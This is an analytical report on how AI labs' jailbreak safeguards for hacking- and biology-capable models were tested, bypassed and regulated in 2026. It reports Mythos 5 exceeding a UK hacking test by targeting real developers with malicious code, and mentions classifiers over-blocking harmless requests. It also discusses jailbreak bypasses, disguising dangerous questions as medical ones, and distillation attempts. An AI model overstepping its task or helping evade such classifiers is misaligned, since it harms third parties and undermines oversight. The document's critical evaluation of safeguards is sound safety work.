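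Anthropic responded that its classifiers treat harder tasks separately. It said the bypass worked only on requests that Fable blocked out of caution, and exposed none of the hacking ability unique to Mythos models. It would settle the matter if an independent team had tried to use the bypass for harder tasks and failed. The government may have run such a test, but it appears not to have published one.

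It is also unclear what officials knew when they issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said it didn't need their review.

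CAISI's opinion is known publicly only from two second-hand accounts, which seem to conflict. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had found the first fixes insufficient. Both could be true, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still be too weak for a model this capable.

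Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. If the suspicion is correct, this would be an incident rather than a demonstration, and the most serious evidence against the release. But Semafor did not know what the suspicion was based on, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company.

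The bypass did not contradict Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, because nobody has suggested that it worked across all kinds of hacking. But the claim covered only the worst kind of jailbreak. Anthropic had not told the public how many smaller ones it expected, or how serious one would have to be before the company withdrew the model. The government then had to set that threshold within a day, and set it much lower than Anthropic would have.

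### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version after Fable's return. It rates each jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on the sum of four scores:

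- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

Reviewers can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

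Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

A shared scale would have given both sides clearer terms in June, but it probably wouldn't have ended the dispute. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass added nothing to existing tools and would rate CJS-0. An official who suspected that it could also expose better hacking skills would rate it higher, and Anthropic and the official would still need a test on harder flaws to settle who was right. The scale also has the usual weakness of marginal-risk comparisons. As other companies release better hacking models, the same jailbreak of Fable will get a lower rating, even though it helps an attacker as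 much as before.

The same post lists what the hacking classifiers are supposed to block, from ransomware to sabotage of power and water systems. The classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless these involve malicious software or other hacking, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects. Scammers have often used chat models for translation and routine correspondence, so a criminal could get a lot of help from Fable without a jailbreak.

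### The cost in harmless requests

At launch, the classifiers passed a request to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, though the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all questions about biology, so a biologist would have met the safeguards constantly, while a novelist might never have noticed them.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added to satisfy the government flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't publish the size of the increase. The June order therefore led to more interruptions for programmers, and it added very little safety if Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

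On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the change cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in tests. People could ask Fable to interpret a blood test or explain a symptom, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

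This change also widened access, and Anthropic offered much less evidence for it than for the launch. The company said it had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on dangerous research. Anthropic gave a figure for the harmless questions the classifier no longer blocked, but none for the dangerous ones it might now miss. Such misses would be serious, because Anthropic said in the same post that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

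Narrowing the filter was probably fairly safe, because the launch version was so broad that Anthropic could remove most of the false alarms while still blocking the dangerous subjects. But disguising a dangerous question as a medical one doesn't work on a filter that blocks nearly all biology, and it is more likely to work on a narrower one. New jailbreak tests on the revised filter, with published results, would have shown how much more often such disguises succeed.

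### Misuse since the release

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is the main public record of what people did with Fable after its release. It covers operations Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic reported that only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model, and in that case somebody had tried to copy a model's abilities through distillation.

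This is mildly encouraging, but the public could use Fable for only about 66 of the roughly 270 days that the report covers (four days in June, then from 1 July). Some misuse from those 66 days may also have been discovered too late for the report. Mythos Preview had been available since April, but only to organisations that Anthropic had selected.

The lack of Fable cases also has several possible explanations. The classifiers may have worked as Anthropic intended. But criminals who were already getting good results from Opus 4.8 had little reason to switch, because Fable cost twice as much and would pass their riskiest requests to Opus anyway. The count may also miss some cases in which a hacker used Fable but Opus wrote the harmful answers, since investigators could reasonably have recorded these as misuse of Opus.

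The report covers only selected cases, so Fable's near-absence from them is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic that it had found no misuse of Fable would be. Anthropic came closer to such a statement on hacking, saying it had found no malicious activity on either type of model. But nobody outside the company could check that claim, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

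The exception matters because distillation was one of the three things Fable's classifiers were supposed to stop. It shows that at least one group thought distillation was worth attempting. Anthropic detected the operation, so this one case doesn't show that the classifiers failed.

Jailbreak demonstrations have been more common than confirmed incidents. Within days of the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable. According to Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. The company also reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. The reply is plausible, because a user can mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for a successful jailbreak of Fable, but Anthropic was again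 judging its own safeguards.

In a more worrying episode, with no malicious user involved, Mythos 5 went beyond one of AISI's hacking tests and targeted real software developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one of them rejected a proposed change containing malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm and said the test conditions did not reflect commercial use. Mythos 5 runs without Fable's classifiers, so the episode is not evidence of how well they work, but it does show how much depends on them, because Fable uses the same underlying model.

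### OpenAI's evidence for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The June order also affected OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the model to a preview for government-approved partners and said wider access would follow within weeks. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to let the government see powerful models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

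In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI described its safety tests as more intensive than for any earlier release. Human experts and outside testers looked for weaknesses, and OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

This amount of computing can't be compared with the 1,000 hours of Anthropic's bug bounty. A good human tester tries fewer attacks than an automated search but chooses them better, and may think of an approach that the search would miss even after millions of variations. The amount of computing also doesn't show how well the search worked. Finding many jailbreaks at first and hardly any after repairs is good evidence of improvement, but a search that finds none from the start may just be bad at finding them.

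OpenAI also argued that an attacker has to complete several steps to cause severe harm, and that its safeguards obstruct each one. If an attack has four steps and the safeguards stop 70 percent of attempts at each, fewer than one attempt in 100 would get through all four. But this is true only if the safeguards fail independently. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had worked even on tasks with many steps, and safeguards at four steps may be little better than at one against a jailbreak like that.

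In early August, OpenAI delayed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the model had reached a "critical" level in safety tests, while The Next Web reports that OpenAI could not rule out that it had. These accounts imply different standards, since delaying a model when a danger can't be ruled out is stricter than waiting for proof.

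When OpenAI released Astra, its main claim about jailbreaks, made in its safety overview, was that the model was "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long interactions. The company had checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked, run new automated attacks, and trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considered high-risk.

Retesting old jailbreaks is necessary, but it mainly shows that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about. The new automated attacks are better evidence, although OpenAI built both the attackers and the defences, so both may miss the same weaknesses. Comparing the new model's resistance to jailbreaks with the previous model's also leaves out how much more damage the new one could do. If Astra is half as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.6 Sol but a successful jailbreak is three times as harmful, the overall risk has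 risen by half.

### Vetted access for defenders

Both companies now offer less restricted models to vetted users. Axios reports that many security professionals had complained that the ordinary versions refused legitimate work. In August OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for these professionals, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives members GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws and refuse fewer risky requests.

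Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, and members of the original Mythos Preview group moved to a level called Specialized Access. A similar programme gives life scientists models with looser biology safeguards. The public version remains restricted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this later model still sends many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models.

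For the public version, a lab has to show that its safeguards hold against strangers, but for the vetted version it has to show that it can recognise trustworthy people and keep everyone else out of their accounts. The jailbreak tests provide no evidence of either of these abilities. Criminals have already used a stolen API key to reach Claude, and a key to a model without hacking safeguards would be far more valuable to them.

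Companies can also choose which outsiders test their models. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not give AISI access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5, and AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable was the least flattering result in Anthropic's launch post. Anthropic has promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and those agencies may be as good as AISI at finding weaknesses. But the public learned what CAISI thought of Fable's safeguards only from Anthropic and an unnamed official.
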